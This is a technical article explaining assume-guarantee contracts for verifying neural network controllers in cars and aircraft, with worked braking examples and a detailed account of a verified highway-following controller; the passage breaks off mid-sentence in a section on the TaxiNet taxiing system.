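# Assume-guarantee contracts for neural network controllers in vehicles

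## Contracts between a component and its surroundings

An assume-guarantee contract specifies how one component of a larger system behaves. The assumption is a condition on the component's surroundings, and the guarantee is what the component does as long as that condition holds. Computer scientists developed the idea around 1980 for programs that run side by side, and later applied it to aircraft and cars, where one firm assembles parts from many suppliers. It suits neural networks that steer or brake vehicles because nobody can prove such a network safe in isolation. Whether the car stops in time also depends on the sensor, the computer, the brakes and the road.

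The developer trains and supplies the network. The integrator, usually the vehicle maker, builds it into a vehicle with sensors, other software and actuators (the machinery that turns a command into brake pressure or a steering angle). Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, which here is the moving vehicle and the traffic around it. The network's command changes the plant's state, the sensors measure the new state, and that measurement becomes the network's next input. This cycle is called the closed loop. Safety is a property of the whole loop, but each party controls only part of it.

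### Why divide the proof

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, think that verifying a model of the whole vehicle at once is probably intractable even without the learned parts, because the number of states multiplies with every component added. A network that reads camera images makes the problem much worse, since colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels allow 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different inputs. The components also need different verification methods, because a method that suits a digital controller, which moves in discrete steps, doesn't suit a vehicle whose speed and position change continuously.

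Even if someone proved a property of the whole vehicle in a single proof, that proof would no longer apply once the developer retrained the network on new data, which changes every weight a little, or the integrator changed its brake supplier. If the proof is divided between the network and the rest of the vehicle, a new network requires a new proof of the network's part only.

Contracts are also useful for commercial reasons. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) wrote *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* for the aerospace and car industries, where vehicle makers had moved from building most things in house to buying entire subsystems. Errors then surfaced late, when the subsystems were first put together, and caused delay and expense. Benveniste et al. use contracts to record the precise division of responsibilities that such a supply chain needs.

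### Where the idea comes from

Assume-guarantee contracts descend from a notation that Tony Hoare published in 1969, building on work by Robert Floyd. The triple {A} c {B} means that if A holds before the program c runs, B holds when c finishes. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the development from Hoare's notation to the present theory.

Hoare's triple works for a program that runs alone. If a second program can change the same memory, the precondition A may be true at the start and false a microsecond later. Cliff Jones addressed this interference in a 1981 monograph, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*. Two years later, Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* proposed adding two clauses to a program's specification. A rely-condition records what the programmer may assume about interference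 from outside, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program itself may cause. Earlier methods proved the finished components one at a time and only then checked that no component invalidated another's proof. Jones thought this check came too late, because it could reveal that people had been building on a wrong assumption. He wanted a method that ruled out such late discoveries.

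Around the same time, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy developed a counterpart for processes that exchange messages instead of sharing memory. Amir Pnueli contributed, among other things, linear temporal logic, a language for stating that something is always true or eventually becomes true. In 1985 he and David Harel defined the reactive system, a program that keeps responding to its environment instead of computing one answer and stopping. A driving controller is a reactive system, so its contract has to cover whole stretches of driving, not just one input and one output.

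The commercial vocabulary of contracts comes from Bertrand Meyer. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) compares a piece of software with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes the client nothing. In software, a violated precondition is a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the supplier's routine. Meyer also points out that a stronger precondition makes the supplier's job easier and the client's harder.

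### The definitions

Benveniste and colleagues express these ideas using sets of runs. A run is a complete history of every signal in the system, such as one approach to one obstacle from beginning to end. A component M is the set of runs it allows, and a condition is the set of runs in which it is true. When two components work together, only runs that both allow can occur, so joining components means taking the intersection of their sets.

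A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component M meets it when

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In other words, the guarantee holds in every run that the component allows and that satisfies the assumption. An environment E, meaning everything outside the component, is admissible when E ⊆ A, so that all of its runs satisfy the assumption. Incer Romeo's version of the first definition requires M, combined with any admissible environment, to satisfy G. The two versions are equivalent because A is itself the largest admissible environment.

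The rule that makes contracts useful needs only two components. Let P be the property wanted of the whole system. If M1 satisfies P under the assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then M1 and M2 together satisfy P. The proof takes one line: M2 ⊆ A, therefore M1 ∩ M2 ⊆ M1 ∩ A ⊆ P. The developer can establish the premise about M1 without ever seeing the vehicle, and the integrator can establish the premise about M2 without opening the network. To discharge an assumption is to show, by proof, test or other evidence, that it holds in the system where the component is used. (The rule as stated requires M2 to satisfy A whatever M1 does. Two components that each rely on the other need a more careful argument, usually an induction over time.)

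Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the rule to a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. M1 is the braking system and the vehicle, and its contract is that the car stops within three seconds of receiving the label "red". M2 is the network that turns camera images into labels, so here the rest of the car relies on the network's output. To check the network, they group training images into clusters and use a verification tool to check that every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre gets the same label as the centre. They do not try to prove that the network labels every picture of a red light correctly.

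A test of the method on a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions started from about 2.7 million labelled inputs and produced 177 regions with a proof. Of these, 125 were proved safe against any wrong advice and 52 only against particular wrong advice. The proofs are real evidence, but they cover only some of the possible inputs, as the paper acknowledges. A picture of a red light that falls outside all the proved regions has no guarantee.

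### A car that has to stop in 43 metres

A smaller example shows the arithmetic. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The network's guarantee is that it commands full braking once the measured gap falls to 43 m. Its assumption has three parts:

- the measured gap is within 1 m of the true gap;
- at most 0.1 s passes between the measured gap crossing the threshold and the brakes taking hold;
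- the brakes then slow the car by at least 5 m/s².

In the worst case, the sensor reads 1 m too long, so at a measured 43 m the true gap is 42 m. The car covers another 2 m during the 0.1 s delay, which leaves 40 m. A car at speed v with constant deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop, which at 20 m/s and 5 m/s² is 40 m. A measured gap of 43 m is therefore just enough, but the car comes to rest as it reaches the obstacle, so a practical design would add a margin.

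To apply the rule here, let M1 be the network, M2 the sensor, onboard computer, brakes and road, and P the property that the car has stopped by the time it reaches the obstacle. The calculation shows that M1 satisfies P under A. The integrator has to show that M2 satisfies A, using measurements of the sensor against a known distance, a timing analysis of the computer, and brake tests on a track. Jones had in mind checking one program's text against another's, so his hope that a final test would never expose a wrong assumption does not fully apply to a physical vehicle.

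The list of three is also incomplete. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" principle, a client who meets the stated obligations is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add conditions afterwards. The three bullet points alone would violate this principle, because the braking contract also requires the car to be going no faster than 20 m/s, the obstacle to be standing still, and the sensor to detect the obstacle before the gap is down to 43 m. If the car were going 25 m/s and all other conditions held, it would in the worst case still hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The scenario description supplies the missing conditions here, but whoever writes a real specification has to think of them.

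### Replacing and combining contracts

Suppose the developer offers a more cautious network that brakes at 53 m. Since 1 + 2 + 50 = 53, and 20²/(2 × 4) is 50, this network stops the car even if the brakes manage only 4 m/s². It can take the old one's place in any vehicle for which the old one was good enough. The general relation is refinement: (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′, that is, when it assumes no more and guarantees no less. (Benveniste and colleagues call this relation dominance; "refinement" is the more common word now. The two inclusions presuppose that each contract is in a standard form in which G already contains every run outside A.)

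Suppose instead that a retrained network brakes at 42.5 m because its developer assumed a gap error of at most 0.5 m. Its contract does not refine the old one, because it assumes a more accurate sensor. Passengers may well prefer the later braking, but the integrator has evidence only that the sensor is accurate to within 1 m, which is no longer enough.

The 53-metre network also has a drawback, because it brakes 10 m earlier every time, even in cars whose brakes are fine. Meyer distinguishes "demanding" routines, which put strong conditions on their callers, from "tolerant" ones, and regards the choice between them as a pragmatic matter of dividing the work. In a car, the choice is also partly about who bears the risk.

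Refinement also makes it clearer which system properties survive retraining. Incer Romeo proves that a system keeps all its properties when one replaces a component with another whose runs are a subset of the original's. A retrained network almost never meets this condition, because it will do something new on some input. The integrator can instead replace the network in the proof with the largest component that meets the contract. The runs of every network that meets the contract are a subset of that component's runs, so the proof holds for all such networks, including those that nobody has trained yet.

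Composition is the operation that produces one contract for two components working together. For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) in the standard form, the joint guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂ and the joint assumption is

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ stands for all the runs outside a set. One might expect the joint assumption to be simply A₁ ∩ A₂. The extra term is there because one component can take care of part of what the other needs. Say the brake supplier guarantees 5 m/s² on the assumption that the road gives enough grip, which means a friction coefficient of at least about 0.51 (5 divided by 9.81). Consider a run with enough grip in which the brakes nevertheless deliver less than 5 m/s². In such a run the brake supplier has broken its guarantee, so the run lies in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) and the joint contract need not exclude it. The condition on deceleration therefore drops out of the joint assumption,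 and the condition on grip takes its place. The demand has moved outwards, from the brakes to the road, where no supplier can discharge it. An icy road does not meet it.

Composing larger contracts can reveal conditions that nobody wrote down. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, automated the calculation for contracts that describe behaviour over time and tried it on an emergency-braking system. Their supervisor component sets a speed according to the distance of the nearest obstacle, and between 15 and 20 m it may command less than 2 m/s. Their vehicle component assumes that in normal driving it never receives a command below 2 m/s. Each contract looks reasonable on its own, but the software found that the two fit together only if the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever no warning is active, a condition that neither contract contains. Mismatches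 of this sort are otherwise discovered on a test track or later. The model is small and many of its numbers are illustrative, so the result demonstrates the method but is little evidence about any actual car.

### When the assumption is false

If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and everything else in the example of the network that brakes at 43 m stays the same, the network still commands full braking at 43 m, as guaranteed, but the car hits the obstacle. In the worst case, the brakes take hold with 40 m left, and the car needs 50 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80, or about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). Even with the most favourable sensor error and delay, it has only 44 m to brake in and hits the obstacle at about 6.9 m/s.

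Other broken assumptions have much the same result:

| What goes wrong | Distance left when the brakes take hold | Deceleration | Worst-case impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0 |
| Weak brakes | 40 m | 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 32 m | 5 m/s² | 8.9 m/s |
| Gap reads 5 m too long | 36 m | 5 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |

Weak brakes and a slow computer happen to give the same impact speed, so an investigator could hardly tell from the wreck which was the cause. The contract and a record of the signals would let the investigator identify the cause and who was responsible for it, because the contract assigns each of the three conditions to somebody.

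It does nothing for the people in the car. The definition M ∩ A ⊆ G is equivalent, as Benveniste and colleagues note, to

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

The contract permits every run outside A. If a car's brakes never reach 5 m/s², a network that ignores the obstacle meets the contract just as well as one that brakes on time. Meyer writes that a software routine is "not bound to do anything" if its precondition fails. If the assumption is the empty set, no run satisfies it, so every component meets the contract. A proof that a network meets its contract is therefore only as good as the evidence for the assumption, and a developer can always make the proof easier by assuming more. A court might not divide blame the way the contract does.

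The safeguard is the other half of the definitions, the requirement E ⊆ A, and the integrator has to check it for the actual vehicle. A weaker check is not enough. Benveniste and colleagues call a set of components incompatible only when at least one assumption fails in every possible environment. By that standard a car that stops on dry asphalt and slides on ice has perfectly compatible parts. Conditions also change after the check. Brake pads wear and tyres age, and a sensor that was accurate to 1 m in the factory may not be after a repair. (Some assumptions, such as a sensor's accuracy, hold only most of the time, and for those there are contracts with probabilities in them.)

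Păsăreanu and colleagues propose run-time guards, software that checks inputs while the car drives and triggers a fail-safe action when one falls outside the conditions of the proof. Guards work well for conditions that can be observed before the car relies on them. For example, a guard can compare two distance sensors long before the gap shrinks to 43 m. Deceleration is harder to check because the car has to brake to measure how strong its brakes are. Unless the car has recently braked hard on the same kind of road, the guard gets its first reading of 4 m/s² with 40 m left, which is 10 m less than the car needs.

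## A neural highway controller proved safe under stated assumptions

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, divide a safety proof this way for a car following another on a highway. The problem came from the ABZ 2025 conference's case study, which included a written specification, the traffic simulator highway-env and some trained networks. The network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating, and the car must never hit the one in front.

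Prebet and colleagues proved that a rule for choosing actions is safe. They then trained two networks of their own and checked them against the rule, and both failed. The study matters here mostly for its assumptions. To apply the rule to a network, they had to state what the software and brakes around the network must do, and the simulator that came with the case study did not meet those requirements.

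### When it is safe to follow

The model has one straight lane and two cars, each of length L. The car under control is the ego car, and the one in front is the lead car. Their positions x_e and x_o refer to the same point on each car, so they collide if the positions come closer than L. Their speeds v_e and v_o stay between zero and a limit V. The lead car may accelerate or brake at any moment, with a deceleration of up to b_max. The ego car's brakes may be weaker, but they always manage at least b_min. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals. (The paper writes decelerations as negative numbers; here they are positive. It also proves the mirror-image case, with the other car behind, but its work on networks covers only following.)

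Suppose the lead car brakes as hard as it can, and the ego car only as hard as it is sure to manage. The lead car then stops after v_o²/(2b_max) and the ego car after v_e²/(2b_min). They stay clear of each other if

x_e + v_e²/(2b_min) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2b_max).

Once this stopping condition holds, braking preserves it, because the ego car's projected stopping point cannot move forward and the lead car's cannot move back.

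Idling or accelerating uses up road before the controller gets its next chance to brake. For an acceleration a, the extra room needed is

(a/b_min + 1)(aT²/2 + v_eT).

The second bracket is the distance covered in T seconds, and the term a/b_min accounts for the longer braking distance from a higher speed. The study sets T to 1 second, L to 5 m, and both b_max and the acceleration to 5 m/s². It uses either 3 or 5 m/s² for b_min. If both cars are doing 20 m/s, the formulas give these minimum gaps between the two positions:

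| Action for the next second | Gap needed if b_min is 3 m/s² | Gap needed if b_min is 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 31.7 m | 5 m |
| Idle | 51.7 m | 25 m |
| Accelerate | 91.7 m | 50 m |

The set of actions that the rule allows in each state is a control envelope. Many controllers can stay within the same envelope, so a network can still learn to save energy or spare passengers sudden braking. In the proof of the whole system, the envelope serves as the largest component that meets the contract.

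### A proof for a drive of any length

Prebet and colleagues state the safety claim in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. Its programs can set a variable to an arbitrary value, discard every run in which some test fails, or let variables change according to a differential equation. An asterisk after a program means that it repeats any number of times. The formula [α]φ is true if φ holds after every possible run of the program α. Hoare's triple {A} c {B} thus becomes A → [c]B, and the claim about the highway has the form

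start → [(control; motion)*] x_e + L ≤ x_o.

In each round, the lead car picks any acceleration it can achieve. The ego car's controller then picks an action from the envelope, or does nothing if it last ran less than T seconds ago. Then both cars move. The start condition includes the stopping condition because no controller can prevent a collision if the cars start too close together.

The asterisk allows any number of rounds, so nobody can prove the formula by working through them one at a time. The proof uses induction, which needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every round and rules out a collision. Here the invariant is essentially the table's rule, with T replaced by the time left until the controller must run again. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checked the proof for the following car in about 15 seconds and about 21,000 steps.

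In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) sought a safety proof because many tools for neural controllers analyse the closed loop only for a limited time, often a matter of seconds. A cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. Other tools check a network's inputs against its outputs without modelling the vehicle.

The proof also holds for any values of T, L, V and the brake limits, as long as they have the right signs and order. An integrator with different brakes can therefore use its own values without proving anything new about the cars' motion, but the developer has to test the network against particular values.

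### From the proof to a test of the network

A tool called ModelPlex reduces the envelope to a condition on one control step. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car at position p > 0 whose controller sets the velocity directly and must keep p positive. If the controller runs at least every T seconds, a velocity v is safe as long as p + Tv > 0. ModelPlex turns this into a formula relating the values before and after a step. The new velocity v⁺ must satisfy p + Tv⁺ > 0, and the controller must reset its clock and leave the position unchanged. Whenever the formula is true, the envelope allows that step. The formula covers only one step because the induction already covers later ones.

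For the highway, the formula has to refer to the network's three outputs, which are scores for braking, idling and accelerating. The controller takes the action with the highest score, or the slower action if there is a tie. Prebet and colleagues wrote a version of the controller with these outputs and proved in KeYmaera X that it refines the original, meaning that every state it can bring the cars into is one the original could also reach. The resulting condition, the monitor, is true if the network brakes, or if it idles or accelerates and the gap is large enough for that action.

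The method that turns the monitor into a test of a network is VerSAILLE, which Teuber and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper. The network passes if

invariant → monitor

is true for every input it could receive together with the output it gives. This formula is the network's verification condition, a logical formula whose truth establishes that a component meets its contract. In the table's example with b_min at 3 m/s², the network must brake at any gap between 31.7 m and 51.7 m. From there up to 91.7 m it may brake or idle, and beyond that it may do as it likes. Below 31.7 m the test requires nothing at all. As with any contract, the network is free outside its assumption, and the proof shows that a car which starts inside the invariant never leaves it. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds no input at which the invariant is true and the monitor false, the network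 inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

Most network verifiers can't run this test, because they accept only linear constraints and braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a verifier, now called NCubeV, that approximates the nonlinear constraints with linear ones, passes the resulting problems to an existing tool and then checks the doubtful cases exactly. NCubeV can list every region of the input space where a network fails.

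Prebet and colleagues describe the link between their proof and the network test as gapless. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, are more reserved about the earlier VerSAILLE work, although Teuber co-wrote the paper. They point out that the network and vehicle proofs were joined with pen and paper, and that no machine checked whether the property proved of the network was the one the vehicle proof needed. If that step contained a mistake, both proofs could be correct without establishing that the car is safe.

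### What the test takes for granted

The full formula mentions the car's acceleration and several clock readings, but the network neither receives these as inputs nor sets them. Other software does that. To remove them, Prebet and colleagues wrote a formula called nnCtx, short for the network's context, which describes what happens around the network:

- if "brake" has the highest score, the car slows down by between b_min and b_max;
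- if "idle" wins, the acceleration is exactly zero;
- if "accelerate" wins, it is exactly the maximum;
- no more than T seconds pass between runs of the controller, and the software records the time of each run;
- the ego car is behind the other car, by at least L;
- the constants have the right signs, and b_min is no greater than b_max.

KeYmaera X then proved that, whenever nnCtx is true, the full test is equivalent to a simpler one that uses only the two positions, the two speeds and the three scores. The developer can run the simpler test without knowing anything about the vehicle's software. However, nnCtx is now an assumption, and someone has to show that it holds for the actual vehicle.

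It is not the only one. The supplied networks can also receive the states of up to three cars beyond the lead car, so a separate formula, nnSpec_add, restricts what those cars may do and fixes how the inputs are scaled. Further assumptions sit in the traffic model itself. Prebet and colleagues had no need to allocate these duties, since they did both jobs themselves. For a separate developer and integrator, the division would look roughly like this:

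| Condition | Where it appears | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the invariant, every output satisfies the monitor | Network test | Developer, by proof |
| Each command produces the stated acceleration | nnCtx | Integrator, by tests of brakes and drive |
| The highest score decides, and ties go to the slower action | nnCtx | Integrator, by checking the code |
| The controller runs at least every T seconds | nnCtx | Integrator, by timing analysis |
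| The stopping condition holds when the network takes over | Start of the proof | Integrator, by a check at that moment |
| The inputs are the true positions and speeds | Input list | Integrator, by sensor tests |
| The scaling of the inputs matches the scaling in the test | nnSpec_add | Developer states it, integrator implements it |
| The lead car never brakes harder than b_max | Traffic model | Nobody can prove it; the integrator has to defend the figure |
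| Each car beyond the lead car is faster than the one behind it | nnSpec_add | Nobody can prove it |

The developer has one line to itself. It is a hard one, but everything else falls to the integrator or to no one.

The safety guarantee depends on the car being able to brake at the declared minimum, b_min. Suppose the integrator declares 5 m/s² and the developer proves the network safe for that figure. At 20 m/s, the network may then neither brake nor accelerate at a gap of just over 25 m. If a wet road limits the ego car's brakes to 3 m/s² and the lead car makes an emergency stop at 5 m/s² just after the controller has run, the ego car travels 20 m before it reacts and then hits the lead car at a relative speed of about 9.7 m/s (35 km/h).

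The assumption that an idling car has exactly zero acceleration is also stronger than it looks. Air resistance slows a real car, which doesn't reduce safety here, but a 3 per cent descent accelerates it at about 0.3 m/s². That adds roughly 2 m to the gap needed for idling at 20 m/s, not counting the slope's effect on braking.

Prebet and colleagues adopt the condition on further cars only "for now", so that the lead car can avoid hitting the car ahead of it. A lead car that hit something would stop far more abruptly than b_max allows. But when traffic is bunching up at the end of a queue, the cars further ahead are slower. The condition therefore excludes the situation in which a driver is most likely to need the brakes, and a network that passed the full test would still not be proved safe there.

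The scaling is easier to get right, but mistakes in it are also easy to miss. The network receives the distance to the lead car divided by 5V, which is 200 m in this study, and the difference in speed divided by 2V. A gap of 40 m is therefore entered as 0.2. If the integrator's software divided by 100 m instead, the network would receive 0.4 and respond as if the gap were 80 m, even though every proof about the network would remain valid.

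In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) call this separation between meaningful quantities and network inputs the embedding gap. Their example is a car that must stay on a road 6 m wide in a cross-wind, with sensor readings from −4 to 4 m rescaled to between 0 and 1. The safety condition applies to readings within 3.25 m of the centre line. The query sent to the network verifier replaces 3.25 with 0.90625, which a road engineer has no way to judge. Their tool, also called Vehicle, lets the user write the condition and the scaling once, in metres, and generates the versions needed for training, the network verifier and the theorem prover. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the combined proof fails if someone retrains the network afterwards.

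This would remove some of the errors that people make when they write the same condition three times. It would not help directly with the highway controller, because the 2025 version of Vehicle accepts only linear conditions. The integrator would still have to make sure that the code in the car scales its inputs as the specification does.

### A brake command that could speed the car up

Before verifying anything, Prebet and colleagues examined how the supplied networks acted on the car and found that the simulator did not follow its specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down unless it is already stopped. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a reference speed by one step of 5 m/s, and a simple low-level controller then moved the actual speed towards the reference. If the car was doing 10 m/s with a reference of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the reference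 to 15 m/s, so the car accelerated. In a talk in June 2025, Prebet and colleagues showed that the opposite command, "faster", could similarly slow the car down if the reference was still below the actual speed.

This violates the first line of nnCtx. A network could choose "brake" in every state where the monitor requires it, and so fully satisfy its part of the contract, while the car gained speed. Analyzing the network could not have exposed the problem, because the verifier assumes nnCtx is true. Prebet and colleagues found it by reading and checking by hand. A quick trial of the command might have missed it, since "brake" does slow the car whenever the new reference speed is below the actual one.

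The simulator's designers made a reasonable choice, since lowering the target speed is an ordinary way to control a car. The problem arose because two parties used the word "brake" for different things, and the three scores passed between them did not show the difference.

Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as binding, switched the simulator to direct commands and trained new networks, so none of the crashes reported below comes from this mismatch. The replacement setting is also easy to misconfigure. It expects two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters a list of the intended accelerations instead, the simulator spreads the actions between the first two entries. For example, entering −5, 0 and 5 would limit the actions to between −5 and 0, and the car would be unable to accelerate.

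### What the verifier found

The larger of the two new networks had two layers of 256 neurons. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives through the simulator's default traffic. NCubeV then analyzed it for 3.6 hours, considering only the ego car and the lead car, and returned 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network's action violated the monitor. Each region came with a sample input, from which Prebet and colleagues started further simulations. These produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. When they made the lead car brake hard, there were 3,593 crashes.

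The reason appears to be that training gave the network little occasion to learn to keep its distance. Highway-env moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of equations devised to study congestion, and cars that follow it hardly ever make an emergency stop. The ego car also always had its full 5 m/s² of braking during training, although the specification allows for weaker braking. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the default set-up starts its drives from only a small part of the possible situations.

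They changed all of this for the smaller network, which had two layers of 16 neurons. Four fifths of its training drives began inside the invariant. In every control round each of the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop. Training could run for up to 40,000 steps instead of 20,000, and to make the task easier the ego car's brakes were now certain to deliver 5 m/s². The smaller network then completed 1,000 test drives behind a braking lead car without a crash. Verification, this time with two to five cars, still found thousands of failures:

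| | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled drives | 0 (default traffic) | 0 (braking lead car) |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions that violate the monitor | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, braking lead car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The last two rows don't establish that the smaller network drives worse, because the counts depend on how finely the verifier divides the input space, and the two tests used different numbers of cars and different assumptions about the brakes. The verifier chose the simulations' starting states because the network misbehaves there, and the table doesn't show how often a car would reach such a state, so the counts aren't crash rates.

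The counts show how little the crash-free test drives established. By the usual statistical estimate, no crashes in 1,000 independent drives is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and that limit applies only to drives sampled in the same way. A verifier covers every state inside the invariant, including those that the sampling almost never reaches. Many of the violations would be harmless in ordinary traffic, because the monitor guards against the most dangerous thing the lead car could do, and the lead car usually does something less dangerous.

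### Driving with a network that failed

The same monitor can protect a car while it drives, and Prebet and colleagues tried this with the larger network in two ways. The first follows VeriPhy, a method that checks each action the network chooses and substitutes a fallback, here braking, if the action fails. The second uses Justified Speculative Control, a shield that removes the unsafe actions so that the network selects its highest-ranked action from the rest.

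They ran 1,000 drives for each arrangement, all starting inside the invariant, with a lead car that made emergency stops and an ego car whose brakes delivered only b_min. The unprotected network crashed in 996 drives, but it never crashed with either the VeriPhy monitor or the shield. In default traffic, where the network didn't crash even without protection, the monitor lowered the average reward (the score the network learned to maximise) from 17.63 to 16.72, while the shield left it unchanged. The shield could sometimes let the car idle where the monitor made it brake.

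These results are strong, but they come from simulation. The monitor was a Python version without the verified machine code that the full VeriPhy method generates. The original shield relies on its safety check only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this precaution would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore dropped the precaution, so the experiment continued even when the model's assumptions were false. They checked only whether the car was still inside the invariant, and they had to relax the speed limits in that check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above V.

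Once a shield is in place, the guarantee against collisions no longer depends on what the network has learned, so the developer has nothing left to prove about collisions. The integrator must show that the shield works and that all the other conditions in the table of duties hold. But the shield relies on nnCtx just as the network does. With the simulator's original commands, the shield would have ruled out "accelerate" and chosen "brake", but a car travelling at 10 m/s with a reference speed of 20 m/s would still have sped up.

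### Crashes that the proof rules out

Some of the smaller network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof, according to which braking inside the invariant always prevents a crash. In 181 of the simulations in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking lead car, the ego car crashed even when Prebet and colleagues overrode the network and made the car brake at once.

The explanation is how the simulator calculates motion. In the model, speed changes continuously, but the simulator advances in short time steps and treats speed as constant within each, an approximation known as Euler's method. In the 43-metre example, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. A calculation that uses the speed at the start of each step gives 41 m with ten steps a second and 40.1 m with a hundred. A car that should stop just short of an obstacle can therefore hit it in the simulator. When Prebet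 and colleagues made the steps finer, these crashes under braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network itself had caused remained, so the coarse steps account for very few of the thousands of failures.

The simulator was clearly wrong about those braking distances. Elsewhere it's less obvious whether the model or the simulator was wrong, as Prebet and colleagues admit. They had treated their model as correct throughout, and they ask whether they should instead have left the commands alone and built a different model around them. They think their choice was justified because the written specification supported it, but they add that other projects may have no such document. Without one, an integrator who finds that the model and the simulator disagree can't tell which of them describes the car. Even if the two agree, the actual vehicle may differ from both.

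### Size, rounding and exact inputs

The networks in this study are tiny. The second attempt used only 32 neurons because verification time grows exponentially with network size. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by applying contracts inside the network. Its program, CoVeNN, cuts a network between layers into two or more parts. It calculates limits on the values that can cross each cut, which serve as a guarantee for the earlier part and an assumption for the later one. The initial limits are usually too loose to prove anything, so CoVeNN guesses tighter ones from sampled inputs, has an existing verifier check them, and relaxes them by whatever amount the verifier could not confirm.

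The better version of CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties across seven networks. The two leading verifiers it builds on proved only 14 and 11 on their own, mostly because they ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. CoVeNN proved 13 of the 20 properties for the largest network, which had 110 layers and about a million neurons.

That is an impressive gain, but it covers only part of what verifying the highway controller requires. All 140 properties concern robustness, for example that an image keeps its label when the pixels change slightly, and none involves a vehicle or a closed loop. The underlying verifiers handle linear conditions but not squared speeds. Duong and colleagues also designed CoVeNN to report either that a property holds or that the result is unknown, so it would not have produced the lists of failures that were the most informative result of the highway study.

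Rounding is a problem even for small networks, because the proofs treat a network's calculations as exact while the computer in a car rounds every number. Daggitt and colleagues note in the *Vehicle* paper that networks in practice use between 4 and 32 bits per number, that this mismatch has already undermined the correctness of some verifiers, and that nobody yet knows how best to handle it. In the highway controller, rounding errors matter most where the scores for "brake" and "idle" are nearly equal, because a tiny change can then reverse the decision. The developer's proof covers the network file, but the integrator may choose the chip and the number format, so the contract should also state the format.

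Finally, the test assumes that the network receives the true positions and speeds. If the sensors have known error limits, the integrator can allow for them with a larger gap. An error of 1 m in the distance requires an extra 1 m. An error of 0.5 m/s in the ego car's own speed adds about 3.4 m to the braking distance when braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s. The cross-wind example in the *Vehicle* paper assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m. When a network estimates its position from camera images, the equipment does not come with such a limit.

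## An aircraft taxiing system: deriving the requirement on the network

The highway controller received positions and speeds as numbers, so Prebet and colleagues could specify which actions were safe for which inputs. Nobody can do that for a network that reads camera images, because no formula defines the set of pictures that show a car 40 m away. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by analysing everything except the camera and the network, and calculating which network outputs the rest of the system can tolerate. An integrator can do this before any network exists and give the developer the result as a requirement.

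Păsăreanu and colleagues take as their example TaxiNet, a network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They liken the system to the lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise controls already in cars. TaxiNet has 24 layers. It takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's offset from the centre line, in metres, and its heading relative to that line, in degrees. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into steering commands. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

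The 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu and colleagues already included the idea that some of a network's mistakes matter less than others. A car must never mistake a green light for red or a red light for green, but it might safely mistake green for yellow. A person had to decide which mistakes were tolerable, and the proposal left open how a contract for the network related to the safety of the whole vehicle. The 2023 method uses the controller and the vehicle to calculate which mistakes are tolerable.

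### Nine estimates and three commands

To keep the calculation finite, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the offset and the heading into three ranges each. The aircraft counts as centred within 2.7 m of the line, and as straight within about 11.7 degrees of it. The network can therefore give nine different estimates, to which the controller responds with only three commands:

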